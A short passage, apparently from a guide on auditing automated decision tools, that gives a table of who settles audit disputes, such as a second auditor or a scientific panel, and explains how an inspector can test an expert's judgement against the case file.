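| A private auditor passed the tool, but complaints continue | A second auditor whom the authority chooses | The second auditor has rerun the first test and tested what people complain about |
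| The provider and an independent tester disagree | The scientific panel | It identifies the choice of data or method that explains the difference |

The checks in the last column catch answers to the wrong question, but they do not prove that an expert is right. An inspector can also ask what would have changed the expert's mind. If the expert says that fewer than 100 people with employment gaps would have been too few to judge, the inspector can check the file for the actual number.
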